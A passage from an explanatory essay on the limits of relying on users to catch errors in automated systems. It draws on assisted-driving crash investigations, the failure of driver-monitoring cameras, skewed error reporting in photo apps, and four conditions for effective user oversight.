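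Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't show that FSD is more dangerous than an unassisted driver, because that comparison would need the distance driven in poor visibility and a complete count of crashes. The agency has asked for mileage, but it believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The findings do show that drivers can't count on a warning when the cameras fail. Glare that blinds the cameras can also dazzle the driver, so the human check may be weakest just when it is needed. Fog may be less of a problem for a driver who is asked to take over. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022), a simulator study with 30 people, found that visibility had no significant effect on takeover control time.

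### Drivers who stop watching

A warning also fails if the driver ignores it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal 2024 crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. In both, a Ford hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) concludes that the driver in the San Antonio crash was looking at the car's screen and relying too heavily on the automation. That driver had received two alerts to watch the road about 30 seconds before the crash, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*.

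In San Antonio, the driver of the car ahead had changed lanes moments earlier and avoided the same obstacle, so an attentive person had a chance of avoiding it. But in the second crash, in Philadelphia, a driver who swerved around the stopped cars then hit a barrier. The Ford driver in Philadelphia was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone, so automation was only one of several causes.

Ford's cabin camera was supposed to catch inattention, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. With a hypothetical five-second timer, a driver could look away for four seconds, look up for half a second and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road 11% of the time. The camera also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

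On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, so the monitoring may have failed completely. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active.

### What corrections leave out

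Users can also help to improve a component by reporting its errors. For errors of kind $k$, the number of reports is roughly

$$R_k = N_k\, v_k\, r_k,$$

where $N_k$ is the number of errors, $v_k$ is the chance that the user notices one, and $r_k$ is the chance that a user who notices reports it.

Suppose a photo app shows 1,000 wrong pictures and leaves out 5,000 right ones. Users notice 80% of the wrong pictures and 2% of the omissions, and they report 1% of what they notice. The developer then receives eight reports of wrong pictures and one of an omission, although omissions are five times as common.

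Acting on user reports can make the app worse. If the developer raises the cut-off, wrong pictures might fall to 500 and omissions rise to 7,000, which would reduce reports by 40% but increase total errors by 25%. Blocking a label is an extreme version of this, because users can't report a label they never see.

Whether an error gets reported also depends on who encounters it. Alciné could see the error and knew how to draw attention to it. Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees wanted to challenge wrong results through direct feedback, but a blind user can only report an error after finding another way to detect it. Some of these users also face more errors than average. The researchers cite estimates that commercial software reads printed English with 99% accuracy and printed Arabic with less than 75%. If Arabic speakers who can't check the text send few reports, the developer may conclude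 that the software reads Arabic well.

Complaints can still change a product. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that Google agreed to add a simple switch back to the classic photo search after users objected to Ask Photos. The switch gives dissatisfied users an alternative, but it doesn't show Google which photographs either search missed.

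A user's silence is also a poor sign that an answer was right. A plant app that trains on every name its users accept will learn some of its own mistakes. The developer of a driving system can record each time a driver brakes or steers against it, but a driver who misses the same hazard as the system provides no correction. Even crashes can go uncounted. The NTSB found that Ford's data collection doesn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that the regulator's crash data are probably incomplete.

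Developers can find some of the silent errors by asking people to check pictures. A photo app could occasionally show users a few pictures from below the cut-off and ask whether they contain a dog. If the user is blind, the developer would have to ask someone who can see the picture, with the user's permission.

### Four conditions

Relying on users to catch errors works only when they can see the error, checking takes little effort, they have enough time, and they can undo the harm.

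| Case | Error visible | Checking cheap | Enough time | Harm reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo search, wrong picture shown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photo search, picture left out | Rarely | No | Usually | Usually |
| Google Photos' label in 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Image description for a blind user | Often not | Sometimes | Usually | Depends on the use |
| Mushroom app, user plans to eat the find | Not to a novice | No | Yes, before the meal | No |
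| Assisted driving in glare | Sometimes | No, it takes constant attention | Often not | No |

A more accurate component makes errors rarer, but it doesn't supply a missing condition for user oversight. Designers can sometimes supply it. Differing descriptions of the same image help a blind user notice some errors, and an earlier alert gives a driver time to react, provided the car detects the problem. No design can undo an insult or a poisonous meal, so the supplier has to prevent those errors or keep the product out of that use.

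The conditions also depend as much on the user as on the product. If an app gives a gardener and a forager the same wrong name for a plant, the gardener can safely discover the mistake later, but the forager may already have eaten the plant.
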